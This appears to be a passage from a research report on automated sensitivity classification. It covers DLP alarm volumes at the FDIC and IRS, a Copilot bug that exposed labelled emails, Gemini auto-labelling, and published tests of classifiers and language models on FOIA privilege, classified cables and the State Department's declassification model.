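The FDIC's tool flagged 604,178 possible violations in the six months to the end of February 2016. Staff escalated 91 of them for investigation, or about one in 6,600. Nobody examined most of the alarms, so this ratio doesn't measure the tool's precision. Nearly two thirds of the alarms came from people copying files to USB sticks and other removable media, and one employee was responsible for reviewing them. Even at a minute each, this would have taken about 36 hours a day. Staff therefore checked USB alarms only for people who had recently left the agency.

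The tool did catch a serious leak. In October 2015 it flagged about 1,200 documents that a departing employee had copied to a USB device, and the files contained at least 10,000 Social Security numbers. The FDIC took more than four weeks to decide that this was a breach. It didn't report a major incident to Congress until late February 2016, after FDIC OIG had objected to its assessment. In March the FDIC's chairman banned copying to removable media without a director's approval, and by late June only 6% of network accounts could still do so. Such a ban should reduce the number of alarms even if the tool gets no better at judging documents.

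Somewhat better evidence on precision comes from a British telecoms company, where 852 of 8,117 email incidents, or about 10%, were real data loss. The figures come from research by Faiz and colleagues, as reported in Prophet Security's *Why Most DLP Alerts Go Uninvestigated* (2026). Prophet Security sells software for investigating alerts, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The counts also leave out every leak that the tool failed to flag.

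Missed leaks are harder to count, but one large leak happened at the IRS. In November 2020 a contractor gave a news organisation the tax information of thousands of the wealthiest Americans, even though the agency had a data loss prevention (DLP) tool. Auditors had found the year before that the parts of the tool that scan stored files and monitor employees' computers still weren't working, more than eight years after the project began. We therefore can't tell from this leak which method of recognising text failed, if any did.

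All three parts were in place by the time of TIGTA's *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve the Data Loss Prevention Solution* (2024). They recorded about 350,000 incidents in 2022 and 445,000 in 2023, counts that do not separate real losses from false alarms. The auditors then tried to get made-up taxpayer data out. The public version of the audit redacts most of the details, but the tool appears to have stopped at least one straightforward attempt. The auditors got data out by other routes and read it on a personal device. The federal oversight website lists TIGTA's recommendation to tighten the rules as still open. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) also found deficiencies in the Environmental Protection Agency's data loss prevention, although the agency's security programme scored well overall.

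### Sensitivity labels and the Copilot fault

Many organisations record the judgment on the file so that each tool does not have to make it again. A sensitivity label is a tag, such as Public, Internal or Confidential, that stays attached to a file or email. Other software can read the label and then encrypt the file, stop people sending it outside the company, set how long it is kept, or block an AI assistant from using it. These protections depend on the label being right and on somebody having set up a rule that uses it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file can be labelled Highly Confidential without any rule to stop Microsoft's assistant from using it.

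Rules that look for a label also miss sensitive files without one. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft plans to add a control that keeps such files out of answers from Cowork, one of its assistants, and estimates a January 2027 release.

Labels can also spread much as they do in derivative classification. Since July 2026, a file that Microsoft 365 Copilot creates has inherited the highest label among its sources. Kusenberg (2026) found this in *Copilot Created the Document* when he had Copilot write a report on an invented acquisition. Copilot does not assess the new text's sensitivity, so a report that takes only a harmless date from a Highly Confidential file will still be labeled Highly Confidential.

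Copilot, an assistant built on language models, searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. It shows employees only what they already have permission to open, but John (2026) notes in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that this can be a great deal. An organisation can also write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that bars Copilot from using anything labelled Confidential. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a rule when it was working properly. The tester sent a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot what it could find. Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but could not disclose the contents.

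In early 2026 rules of this kind failed for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, so Copilot summarised messages it should have skipped. Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that threads in the two affected folders presumably included incoming messages.

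A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That limits the harm considerably, since Copilot was showing people emails from their own folders. But the rule was meant to keep those emails out of Copilot altogether, and for about three weeks or more it did not. The labels were correct, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped. Testing the rule on a sent email before release might have helped, as Office365ITPros suggests.

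Even when a rule works, protected material can still reach Copilot or appear in its answers through citations, file titles and documents that users upload with their questions, according to Bertram. Some of these gaps have separate controls, and Microsoft says DLP policies can also block a question that itself contains sensitive information.

### Products in which a language model chooses the label

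Google Drive can label files automatically in two ways. In the older one, an administrator trains a custom classifier on at least 100 example files for each label. In the newer one, which is in beta, the administrator writes plain-language instructions explaining what each label means, what clues identify it and when it should not apply. Gemini, Google's language model, then labels files without any training examples. These instructions resemble a classification guide, except that the company writes them itself and nobody with special authority has to approve them. One of Google's example labels is "Need to Know", but whether someone needs to know a file's contents depends on the person asking as well as the file.

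Google publishes its method for scoring the custom classifiers. Each classifier sets aside a quarter of its examples, labels them without access to the correct answers, and reports its recall for each label. Google describes a score above 80% as high accuracy and recommends reaching it before turning on automatic labelling, but administrators can turn it on at 50%.

Even 80% recall can mean many wrong labels. If a company has 100,000 files, of which 1,000 are confidential, a classifier that chooses between Confidential and Public with 80% recall for each would correctly label 800 files Confidential and wrongly give 19,800 public files the same label. Companies would not see this problem in the test results, because Google advises them to supply roughly equal numbers of examples for each label.

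Google's help page gives no accuracy figure for Gemini's labels. Administrators can see only how many users reviewed one of Gemini's labels in the past 180 days and how many of those users kept it. An employee in a hurry may keep whatever label is there, and the count omits people who ignore the label. To find out how often Gemini is right, a company would have to ask people to label a sample of files without seeing Gemini's answers.

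Google also acknowledges that Gemini sometimes gives identical or nearly identical files different labels. It attributes this to chance in how language models produce answers, and to changes such as a new model version or even the date and time of the request. Automatic labels also tend to rise over time, because the software can raise a label when an edit makes a file more sensitive, but a person has to lower it when an edit makes the file less sensitive. This cautious design will produce some of the same needless secrecy that officials produce when they label files by hand.

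### Which of these problems would remain

A language model can recognise that "he would settle for less than he's asking" reveals a bargaining position, even if none of those words is on a list. The failures of patterns, word lists and fingerprints are therefore poor evidence of how well a model would judge the embassy memo. Results from older classifiers are more relevant, mainly as a warning that markings left in the text can inflate a test score.

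Any detector faces the same false-alarm problem, including a language model. Even if a model was right about 99% of harmless messages, it would overwhelm its reviewers if it screened all of a large organisation's email. It might be more useful for checking alarms that another tool has already raised. If a model checked the 10,094 alarms from the earlier example, kept 95% of the true ones and dismissed 99% of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 90 real leaks and 100 false alarms, which they could read in under ten hours.

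That estimate assumes the model does as well on messages the first tool flags as on ordinary ones. It may do much worse, because the harmless messages that get flagged are the ones that look most like leaks. An email that sends a client's tax return to the wrong accountant can read exactly like one that sends it to the right accountant.

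## How well do models reproduce official decisions in tests?

Researchers test a sensitivity classifier by giving it documents that people have already judged, hiding those judgments, and counting how often the model agrees with them. On government records, the better models usually find between 70% and 90% of what officials or lawyers treated as sensitive, but they also flag a good deal of harmless material. Scores near 99% are suspect, because in at least one test the text still contained the answer. Nobody appears to have published a test of the strongest models of late 2026 on officials' own decisions. The figures below come from smaller or older models and don't show what the best current ones can do.

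### Early tests on cables and British files

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) studied nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s, each marked with the classification level its author had given it. They combined seven kinds of classifier, which used each cable's text and details the sender would know before transmission, such as the subject line, the standard keywords, and the sending and receiving posts. Together, the classifiers found 90% of the classified cables with fewer than 11% false positives.

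Part of that success came from knowing who was writing to whom. Cables from delegations negotiating arms limits and from the embassies in Cairo and Tel Aviv were among the most likely to be marked Secret. A classifier that learns this can help sort a backlog, but it would be little help with the embassy memo, whose four paragraphs all have the same sender. The collection also contained nothing marked Top Secret, and the government had released only the routing details of 410,539 cables, not their text. These cables may not have been the most dangerous to release, since many contained personal information and the share marked Secret was about the same as among the released cables.

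British researchers had a smaller collection that was closer to real release review. It held 3,801 government documents, 502 of which contained sensitive personal information or material about international relations, according to *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2021). Graham McDonald and colleagues used it to train classifiers that looked at grammatical patterns as well as words. Their best combination in 2017 would score a random sensitive document higher than a random harmless one about 74% of the time, according to *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large* (Sariçiçek and Dener, 2026). With guessing, the figure would be 50%. Other researchers can't repeat the work because the documents are still too sensitive to share.

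### Advice given before a decision

Later American work concentrated on one part of FOIA's Exemption 5, the deliberative process privilege, which lets an agency withhold the advice its staff give before it makes a decision, so that officials can argue frankly without expecting their suggestions to be published. To qualify, a passage must be predecisional, meaning that it came before the decision it concerns, and deliberative, meaning that it offers an opinion or recommendation and not just a fact. Agencies must still release any facts they can reasonably separate from the advice, and the privilege lapses when the record is 25 years old.

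If the officer had ended the embassy memo by recommending a low opening offer for the airfield, that recommendation would probably qualify. The host government's published position would not, because it is a fact. A later cable explaining the rent Washington had agreed to pay would not qualify either, because the decision would already be final.

Baron and colleagues used papers from two lawyers in the Clinton White House, Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice, because they couldn't find enough documents that agencies had withheld under this privilege and later released. Those documents would have shown exactly what officials had blacked out. Baron, a FOIA lawyer, marked each paragraph of the Clinton papers as privileged or not, so the labels are a specialist's opinion and not an agency's decision. A real reviewer must also consider whether release would cause foreseeable harm, but Baron left this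 question out because the answer often depends on facts outside the document.

A second FOIA lawyer independently marked 447 of the paragraphs and agreed with Baron on 372 of them, or 83%, which provides a human figure to compare with a model's on this task. In 69 of the 75 disagreements, she would have withheld a paragraph that he would have released. Many of these came from talking points for officials' public appearances, a type of document on which two 2018 court rulings had conflicted. After discussing the disagreements, the lawyers agreed on every paragraph and decided that the privilege applied in 62 of the 75 cases.

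The classifiers did well only when the training and test paragraphs came from the same official's papers and the same lawyer had marked them. Baron and colleagues scored them by F1, which is high only when recall and precision are both high. Under those conditions, the best classifiers scored between 70% and 83%. Classifiers trained on Kagan's papers and tested on Rice's reached at most 57%, and those trained on Rice's and tested on Kagan's reached 54%. A tool that flagged every paragraph would have scored 39% on Rice's papers and 49% on Kagan's.

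Part of that small lead came from headers and signature blocks, which are almost never privileged and are easy to recognise. Without them, the best classifier trained on Rice's papers scored 53% on Kagan's, below the 55% scored by flagging everything. An agency that trained a classifier on one office's records and used it on another's might gain nothing.

Hand-picked keywords did even worse. Before marking any paragraphs, Baron listed words he expected to find in privileged ones, such as "recommendation", "candid" and "option". A search for them found only about a third of the privileged paragraphs. Only "option" from his list was among the 20 words that one of the trained classifiers relied on most heavily as signs of privilege.

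### Language models on the same papers

Language models can attempt this task without any training on marked examples. In 2023, Baron and two colleagues tried an early version of ChatGPT. It did no better than ordinary classifiers, but they found its explanations helpful. Larooij and Graus ran a much fuller test in *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (May 2026) to find out whether a small model on an agency's own computer could do the work, since governments often can't send unreviewed documents to an outside company. They compared Qwen3.5 9B, a free model that ran on a single graphics card, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap and fast commercial model from Google.

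Their data came from the same Kagan and Rice papers. Branting and colleagues had since split these into sentences and marked each one that would be deliberative whatever its context. Larooij and Graus used 4,502 sentences, of which 1,291, or 29%, were deliberative. They put the question to each model in eight ways:

- the bare question of whether the sentence would count as deliberative under Exemption 5;
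- the question with five labelled examples, chosen at random;
- the question with five examples that the model had got wrong when asked the bare question;
- an explanation of the two legal tests, with an instruction to work through them in writing before answering;
- the explanation, the written steps and five of the hard examples together;
- a vote, in which a second copy of the model sees the first one's answer and a third breaks any tie;
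- the written steps, with a second copy criticising the reasoning and a third settling disagreements;
- the same arrangement with hard examples added.

The table converts some of their results into approximate counts and includes two classifiers that Branting and colleagues had trained on the sentences.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Deliberative sentences missed | Other sentences wrongly flagged |
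|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained | 0.72 | 0.62 | 361 | 570 |
| BERT, trained | 0.71 | 0.73 | 374 | 340 |
| Qwen, bare question | 0.46 | 0.71 | 700 | 240 |
| Qwen, three-way vote | 0.40 | 0.77 | 775 | 160 |
| Qwen, steps and hard examples | 0.80 | 0.54 | 258 | 870 |
| Gemini, bare question | 0.81 | 0.55 | 248 | 840 |

Given written steps and hard examples, Qwen missed about 258 deliberative sentences and wrongly flagged about 870 others. A reviewer who checked only the flagged sentences would read 42% of the collection and still miss one in five privileged sentences.

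Whether this beats the trained BERT classifier depends on how serious each kind of error is. BERT missed 116 more deliberative sentences than Qwen at its best but raised about 530 fewer false alarms. Larooij and Graus ranked the methods mainly by recall and by F2, which weights recall above precision. On F2, Gemini scored 0.74, Qwen 0.73 and BERT 0.71. Those gaps are small, and F2 favors tools that flag a lot. Flagging all 4,502 sentences would score about 0.67, better than six of the eight Qwen methods. On F1, BERT was clearly ahead, at 0.72 against 0.66 for Gemini and 0.65 for Qwen.

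The comparison is rough in other ways too. An agency could lower BERT's threshold to catch more sentences, but Larooij and Graus didn't rerun the trained classifiers to measure how many more false alarms this would cause. But BERT also had an advantage that it would often lack in practice. Branting and colleagues shuffled all the sentences together before dividing them into training and test sets, so BERT could train on one sentence of a memo and be tested on the next. On the batch of Kagan's papers where the trained classifiers had done worst, BERT found 57% of the deliberative sentences and logistic regression found 60%. Given written steps and hard examples, Qwen found 75% and Gemini 83%. Those results are the study's best evidence for using a language model on an unfamiliar office's records.

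### Why the bare question suited Gemini and not Qwen

When the models were asked only the question, with no explanation of the privilege, Gemini found 81% of the deliberative sentences and Qwen found 46%. Each model had to rely on what it had learned about American disclosure law in training, and Larooij and Graus attribute Gemini's better result to that knowledge. But Gemini also flagged far more sentences, about 1,880 to Qwen's 835, which would itself increase the number of deliberative sentences it found.

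Both explanations seem to be partly right. If Qwen had flagged another 1,050 sentences at random, it would have found about 200 more deliberative ones. Gemini found about 450 more than Qwen, so its additional selections were better than chance. But when Larooij and Graus gave Qwen an explanation of the two legal tests and had it apply them, its recall rose to 75% and its precision fell to 54%, close to Gemini's figures. Qwen seems to have applied the privilege more narrowly than Gemini at first, and a few sentences of explanation mostly corrected this.

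The same explanation made Gemini slightly worse on both measures. Random examples cut its recall from 81% to 65%. A prompt that helps one model can evidently harm another, so an agency that changes models would need to retest its prompts.

Having several copies of Qwen check each other did not help. Larooij and Graus looked at 1,538 cases in which the second copy disagreed with the first and the third sided with the second. The new answer was right in 740 of them, or 48%. These changes removed 611 false alarms, but they also removed 476 sentences that the first copy had correctly flagged.

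False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in ordinary files. Like Branting and colleagues, Larooij and Graus left out a batch of Kagan's papers in which only 8% of the sentences were deliberative. If Qwen's best method made errors at the same rates on a collection like that, only about one in five of its flags would be correct.

Larooij and Graus also studied the sentences that all eight methods classified correctly. Of the 268 deliberative sentences, 85% contained a first-person word such as "I" or "we", and 75% contained a verb such as "could" or "should", compared with 35% and 17% of the 1,750 non-deliberative sentences. A recommendation is therefore easier to recognise when it sounds like advice than when it is worded as a statement of fact. The test gave the models one sentence at a time, so they couldn't use the rest of the memo as context.

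### When the answer is still in the text

Tests on classified documents have a problem called label leakage, which the White House papers mostly avoid. Some classification markings survive when researchers collect the text, so a classifier can learn that "(S)" means Secret and ignore everything else. It then gets an excellent score but fails on new documents without markings, which are the ones an agency would need it to classify.

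In August 2026, Zainab and colleagues reported that a simple classifier scored 99% on raw diplomatic cables but 86% on cleaned ones. Label leakage probably explains most of the drop. To build the cleaned set of 16,000 cables, the researchers removed the letters that open each paragraph, sentences stating that the cable is classified, and standard notices restricting its distribution.

On the cleaned set, BERT's three-point lead over the simple classifier came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. BERT wrongly flagged about 610 of the 7,613 harmless cables, compared with about 1,060 for the simple classifier. Of the 8,387 sensitive cables, BERT missed about 1,120 and the simple classifier about 1,140. All six classifiers tested found 86% or 87% of the sensitive cables. The cables they missed may contain few words that indicate their sensitivity, or the officials who wrote them may have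 marked them too high. Nobody has checked whether all six classifiers missed the same cables.

The classifiers may still have relied partly on length. The typical sensitive cable in the cleaned set had 276 words and the typical harmless one had 64. Zainab and colleagues tried a classifier that knew only the length and reported, without giving a figure, that it did much worse than the others. So length isn't enough by itself, but a classifier could still combine it with other clues. The simple classifier relied most on ordinary English words, which appear more often in long cables. Comparing sensitive and harmless cables of similar length would be a better check.

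The division into two classes was also a little arbitrary. Zainab and colleagues counted cables marked "Limited Official Use" as sensitive and those marked "For Official Use Only" as harmless, although both markings restrict information that isn't classified. Some of the classifiers' errors may therefore be reasonable judgments.

Removing every trace of a marking is difficult. Sariçiçek and Dener found that a classifier trained on uncleaned cables could give a single letter from a paragraph marking more weight than any word about the subject. They wrote 14 rules to remove such traces, but the neutral placeholder that replaced many of the markings became a weak clue. In their second collection, from a published series of diplomatic documents, the word "declassified" remained in archival notes and made the classifier more likely to predict Secret.

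### Telling one level from another

Most of these tests only require a model to decide whether a document is sensitive. Choosing between Secret and Top Secret is harder, because the order separates them only by how severe the damage would be. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a 2025 report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton tested several classifiers on declassified documents. The best, a successor to BERT called DeBERTa, found just over 70% of the Top Secret documents and had an average F1 of 0.75 across the levels. Older methods had similar overall accuracy but missed more of the Top Secret documents.

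That 70% is based on very few documents. They came from the collection described in *DISC*, which Bass, Albanese and Zampieri built from a public archive on American policy towards Afghanistan, China and the Philippines. Only 146 of its 2,450 documents were Top Secret. If Gelbard and Hamilton held back a fifth of the collection for testing, they had about 29 Top Secret documents, and one more correct classification would have raised recall by more than three points. They warned about the small sample and about markings left in the documents.

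The text in this collection isn't always what the original official read, because the documents are scans and Bass and colleagues used a language model to repair text-recognition errors. In the one example they print, a memo on arms sales to Iran in the 1980s, the software had garbled a word that was evidently "Israel", and the model restored it as "Iran". The repaired memo therefore names the wrong country as the buyer of replacement weapons from the United States, though they describe it as free of errors. An error like this might not change the document's level, but it would matter a great deal to a reviewer.

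Sariçiçek and Dener reported much higher scores for an elaborate version of DeBERTa: 96% accuracy on 9,005 leaked cables with three levels, and 92% on about 24,700 published documents with four. They got these figures by combining three training runs, one of which scored only 87% and 71%. Before the final test, all three had performed about equally well on a separate set of documents, but two then did far better on the test than that check had suggested. Sariçiçek and Dener blame an unlucky starting point for the weak run. An accidental overlap between training and test documents would produce the same pattern, although they say they kept the test set separate. Until somebody repeats the experiment, the lower figures are safer to use.

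Sariçiçek and Dener also trained three small language models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B, on the same documents. Accuracy ranged from 31% to 64%, and they concluded that models of this type are poorly suited to choosing among fixed levels. The scores are too low to support that conclusion. About 59% of the test cables were unclassified, so always answering "unclassified" would have beaten most of the trained models. On the published documents, Qwen2.5 scored 31%, while always answering "Secret" would have scored about 53%. When a model trained on thousands of examples does worse than a constant guess, there was probably a fault in its training. Sariçiçek and Dener also cite Han and colleagues, who trained a similar Llama model on leaked cables and reported at least 98% accuracy, though label leakage could have inflated that score.

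### Commercial models on invented documents

The most capable commercial models in these tests date from 2025, and most of the documents they classified were invented. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, May 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on sorting 1,000 synthetic documents into seven categories, such as medical, financial, confidential and safe. They classified between 75% and 80% of the documents correctly. A free Qwen model that Dobrovolskyi had trained on 78,000 examples of the same categories reached 95%.

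The commercial models' main fault was that they were too cautious. Of the 250 safe documents, Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged 22%, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 33%, GPT-5 flagged 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 63%. Dobrovolskyi deliberately included difficult cases, including harmless documents that look dangerous, so the rates might be lower on ordinary office files. But a tool that flagged even a fifth of harmless files would be of little use for screening a large organisation's documents.

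These scores depend as much on the categories as on the models. All four commercial models classified between 61% and 63% of the financial documents correctly, which looks more like a shared difference from the test's labels than four separate failures. The same Qwen model without the extra training beat all four, at 86%. Dobrovolskyi gave every model the same instructions and did not look for the wording that worked best for each. The confidential category also included documents with Top Secret markings, so a model could sometimes classify a document correctly just by reading its marking.

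An agency considering a current model therefore has little published evidence to rely on. The most helpful test would give unmarked government documents to the strongest model the agency can run on an approved system and compare the model's decisions with those officials actually made.

### Copying officials' mistakes

Even that test would have a weakness, because it would still score models against officials' past decisions. Suppose officials marked 300 of 1,000 paragraphs Secret, and 100 of those markings were needless. A model that repeats every marking gets a perfect score, while one that flags only the 200 paragraphs that need protection gets a recall of 67%, because the test counts its 100 corrections as false releases. A developer who chose between them by score would pick the model that overclassifies.

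A model inherits more overclassification when officials' mistakes follow a pattern. A needless rule in a classification guide gives the model hundreds of consistent examples to learn from. Careless one-off markings are harder to learn, so they tend to show up as disagreements between the model and the label. Souza and colleagues examined their classifier's errors and found many cables that officials seemed to have marked too high, and others that seemed to be marked too low. Such disagreements are worth reviewing, but they won't reveal a mistake that the model has learned to repeat.

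A disagreement also doesn't prove that the official was wrong. Bass and colleagues describe a text about Taiwan's air defences that BERT labelled classified and the archive listed as unclassified. They took this as an example of human error because such information is generally secret and similar material had leaked in 2023. But the official may have been right, since the document could have drawn on newspapers or on figures that Taiwan had published itself.

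Dobrovolskyi used a better method, asking two people to relabel 200 of the test documents without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. His trained model had disagreed with the original label on 25 of them, and both reviewers agreed with the model on 15 of those. No comparable check exists for officials' classification decisions, where the reviewers would also need to know what was sensitive at the time.

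The original classification marking is the wrong target for release review. The government has since released every document in the declassified collections, so a model that reproduces a Secret marking contradicts the later decision to release the document. An agency can instead train a model on past release decisions, as the State Department did, but those also become outdated. The department judged its model partly on its ability to "mimic human review", according to the American Historical Association, and by 2023 it was applying the model to cables from 1998, which raised different concerns from the cables it was trained on.

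## What happened when agencies used models on real records?

Since 2023 the US State Department has used a model, a trained classifier rather than a language model, to help decide which 25-year-old diplomatic cables must stay secret. In the first year, people had to decide only about 20% of the cables, and when they checked samples of the model's releases, they agreed with more than 99% of them. The project worked, but these percentages overstate the model's skill, because reviewers release about 97% of such cables anyway. Other agencies have since begun to test AI on FOIA redactions, and the Pentagon wants to use it in classification itself, but no agency has published results as detailed as the State Department's.

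### Training a classifier on past reviews

A classified State Department cable can lose its classification after 25 years even if nobody has reviewed it. A team of about six people reviewed the cables as they approached that limit. The department produced between 112,000 and 133,000 classified cables in each year from 1995 to 1997. In most years the team couldn't read them all, so it started with those most likely to need protection, according to three department officials in FedScoop's *The Department of State’s pilot project approach to AI adoption*.

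The workload was also about to grow. The more than 650,000 cables that embassies and Washington exchanged in 2006 will need review, and by 2018 the department was producing over 12 million classified emails a year.

In October 2022 five data scientists began a three-month pilot. They trained a model to reproduce the decisions that reviewers had made in 2020 and 2021 on Confidential and Secret cables from 1995 and 1996. They then tested it on cables from 1997, which people had also reviewed. The model scored each cable on a scale from 0, for cables that resembled the ones reviewers had released, to 1, for cables that resembled the ones they had withheld.

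In Perspectives on History (2023), the American Historical Association's magazine, Jeffery Charlston, who headed the reviewing division, stressed that the algorithm doesn't understand what it sorts. Unlike a language model, it can't follow a written classification guide or give reasons for a decision. The project therefore shows how well an agency can automate its past practice on uniform records, but it is little evidence of how a language model would do.

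Cables suited this approach because they have standard headers, subject tags and captions, but the first attempts agreed with reviewers only 50% or 60% of the time. Eric Stein, who was in charge of the department's records programmes, said at the Office of Government Information Services' *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) that the data's structure caused some of the odd results. He also said the team had treated the old human reviews as perfect, which he acknowledged was a risk.

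### Why 97% agreement can mean very little

After the pilot, the department said that the model's reviews were "97%-99% in agreement with the human reviews". But a reviewer could reach 97% agreement and still release every secret. If 30 of 1,000 cables had to stay secret, an official who released all 1,000 unread would agree with a perfect reviewer on the other 970.

The real share is close to that. Reviewers had withheld 3.47% of the 78,023 cables in the 1997 test, so a model that released every cable would have scored 96.53%, according to the State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023). To its credit, the department reported this baseline next to the model's score of 98.97%.

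However, the two scores cover different cables. The team released cables the model scored below 0.01, withheld those above 0.90, and left the rest for people to decide. The 98.97% counts only the 49,590 cables in the first two groups, which were easier. Releasing all of those would have scored 97.85%, so the model did about one percentage point better on them than no review.

The number of errors is a fairer measure. The table compares the model's three piles with the reviewers' decisions. The split of the middle pile is an estimate based on the 3.47% share.

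| Model's decision | Cables | Reviewers had released | Reviewers had withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 |
| None, send to a person | 28,433 | about 26,790 | about 1,640 |
| Withhold | 883 | 164 | 719 |
| Total | 78,023 | about 75,320 | about 2,710 |

A random selection of 48,707 cables would have included about 1,690 that reviewers had withheld. The model's release pile had 346, about a fifth as many. The overall agreement score barely reflects this large improvement.

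That score also obscures how many sensitive cables the model missed. The 346 cables were about 13% of all those that reviewers had withheld, and they went into the pile that most people would never look at. Charlston called the model overprotective by design because only 81% of its decisions to withhold were correct. But it made about twice as many false releases as false withholdings.

Some of the 346 disagreements may not have been the model's mistakes. A reviewer may have withheld a harmless cable, or a database may have recorded the decision wrongly. Some "weren't even review decisions", Stein said in ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot*. The department hasn't published how many fell into each group.

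### Where to set the thresholds

The department said it adjusted its two thresholds to balance accuracy against the labour saved. A more explicit way to choose them is to weight each kind of error by how serious it is.

Let p be the probability that a record is sensitive. Let Cr be the cost of a false release and Cw the cost of a false withholding. Releasing the record does harm only if it is sensitive, so the expected cost is p × Cr. Withholding it does harm only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. Release is cheaper when

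p × Cr < (1 − p) × Cw, which means p < Cw / (Cw + Cr).

If a false release is 99 times as harmful as a false withholding (Cw = 1 and Cr = 99), an agency with no human reviewers should release a record only if the chance that it is sensitive is below the threshold of 1%. If the agency knew only that 3.47% of cables are sensitive, and nothing else about a particular cable, it would have to withhold that cable.

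Now suppose a person can check the record and is always right, and that each check counts as a loss of 0.2. Checking has a lower expected loss than releasing when 0.2 is less than 99p, so when p is above about 0.2%. It has a lower expected loss than withholding when 0.2 is less than 1 − p, so when p is below 80%. The agency should release records with p below about 0.2%, withhold those with p above 80% and send the rest to a person.

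| Chance the record is sensitive | Cost of releasing | Cost of withholding | Cost of a check | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Release |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.20 | Check |
| 50% | 49.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Check |
| 90% | 89.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Withhold |

The middle range is very wide because the loss from a check is so small compared with the loss from a leak. But its width depends heavily on reviewers being right. If they miss one sensitive record in ten, the expected loss from a check is 0.2 plus 9.9p, because some secrets still get out. Withholding then has the lowest expected loss once p exceeds about 7%, down from 80%, while the threshold for release hardly changes.

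Under the same formulas, the department's thresholds of 0.01 and 0.90 would be justified only if a false release were just ten times as bad as a false withholding, and a check were a tenth as bad as a false withholding. Many officials would probably consider a false release worse than that, at least for a cable that names a source.

All of this assumes that the score is a true probability, which it may not be. Reviewers had withheld only 81% of the cables that the model scored above 0.90, but the share would have been at least 90% if the scores were true probabilities. They had withheld 0.71% of the cables that scored below 0.01, which is consistent with the scores. But with the 99-to-1 costs, a 0.71% risk has an expected cost of 0.70, more than three times the cost of a check. An agency with those costs would have wanted a lower release threshold or many more human checks.

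The number of reviewers also matters, because six people can read only so many cables in a year, and each extra one they check takes the place of another. If nobody would otherwise look at tens of thousands of cables before their protection ends, an imperfect model may reduce the number of secrets released.

### The first live review

In 2023 the department used the model on the 121,536 classified cables from 1998. In an initial sorting that took about 20 minutes, the model marked 72,891 cables for release and 1,427 for withholding, and left 47,218 undecided. Charlston wrote that similar undecided cables from 1997 were often ambiguous ones on which human experts might disagree. The model also had trouble with information from other agencies, and Stein acknowledged that it wasn't very good at identifying cables that needed to go to another agency, partly because it had few examples to learn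 from.

Staff then checked the results in two rounds. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024), a poster by the department's data scientists, reports the figures.

| Model decisions checked | Cables checked | Agreement expected | Agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases, first round | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Withholdings, first round | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% |
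| Releases, second round | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Withholdings, second round | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% |

Between the rounds, the data scientists retrained the model on the reviewers' decisions. The share of cables it left undecided fell from 39% to 8%, and the share it marked for release rose from 60% to 91%.

The strangest result is in the last row of the table, where reviewers rejected about 170 of the 405 withholdings they checked in the second round. Stehle and colleagues say the reviewers had misinterpreted the declassification guidance, and that reinforcing the policy solved the problem. This may well be true, and finding the misunderstanding is useful in itself. But they don't report how often reviewers agreed with the model after the correction, so it's hard to tell how many of the 170 cables the model had judged correctly.

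The results for releases matter more, because most of those cables got no human check. In the second round, reviewers disagreed with about 10 of the 2,037 releases. The department accepted the model's decision on about 80% of all cables, or roughly 97,000. If reviewers would have objected to the same share of those 97,000, the department cleared nearly 500 cables that a person would have withheld. Because the sample had so few disagreements, the true number could easily be half that or nearly double. At the same rate, the department would wrongly clear about 2,600 cables in a year with 650,000.

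Jason Baron, the lawyer who had marked the Clinton White House papers, raised this problem at the 2023 meeting. He said that a model with 98% accuracy would make 20,000 errors in a million documents, and one of them might end up in the *Washington Post*. Stein replied that people make mistakes too and asked whether the government should release nothing instead, but he admitted that he didn't have a great answer.

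The department also planned a final check for personal information before posting cables online, and other agencies still had to approve the release of their own information. But the model struggled to identify the cables that needed other agencies' approval, which makes that approval a weaker safeguard.

People made every final decision to withhold a cable. They read every cable the model proposed to withhold or left undecided, so the model could only release cables on its own. It proposed to withhold so few that reading them all took little time. Reviewers withheld about 2% of the 1998 cables, so releasing everything that year would have matched their decisions about 98% of the time.

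### How much work the model saved

By June 2024 the model had processed 450,000 cables and cut the volume people reviewed by 80%, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The 450,000 probably include many of the older cables from the pilot, which used more than 300,000 for training and testing.

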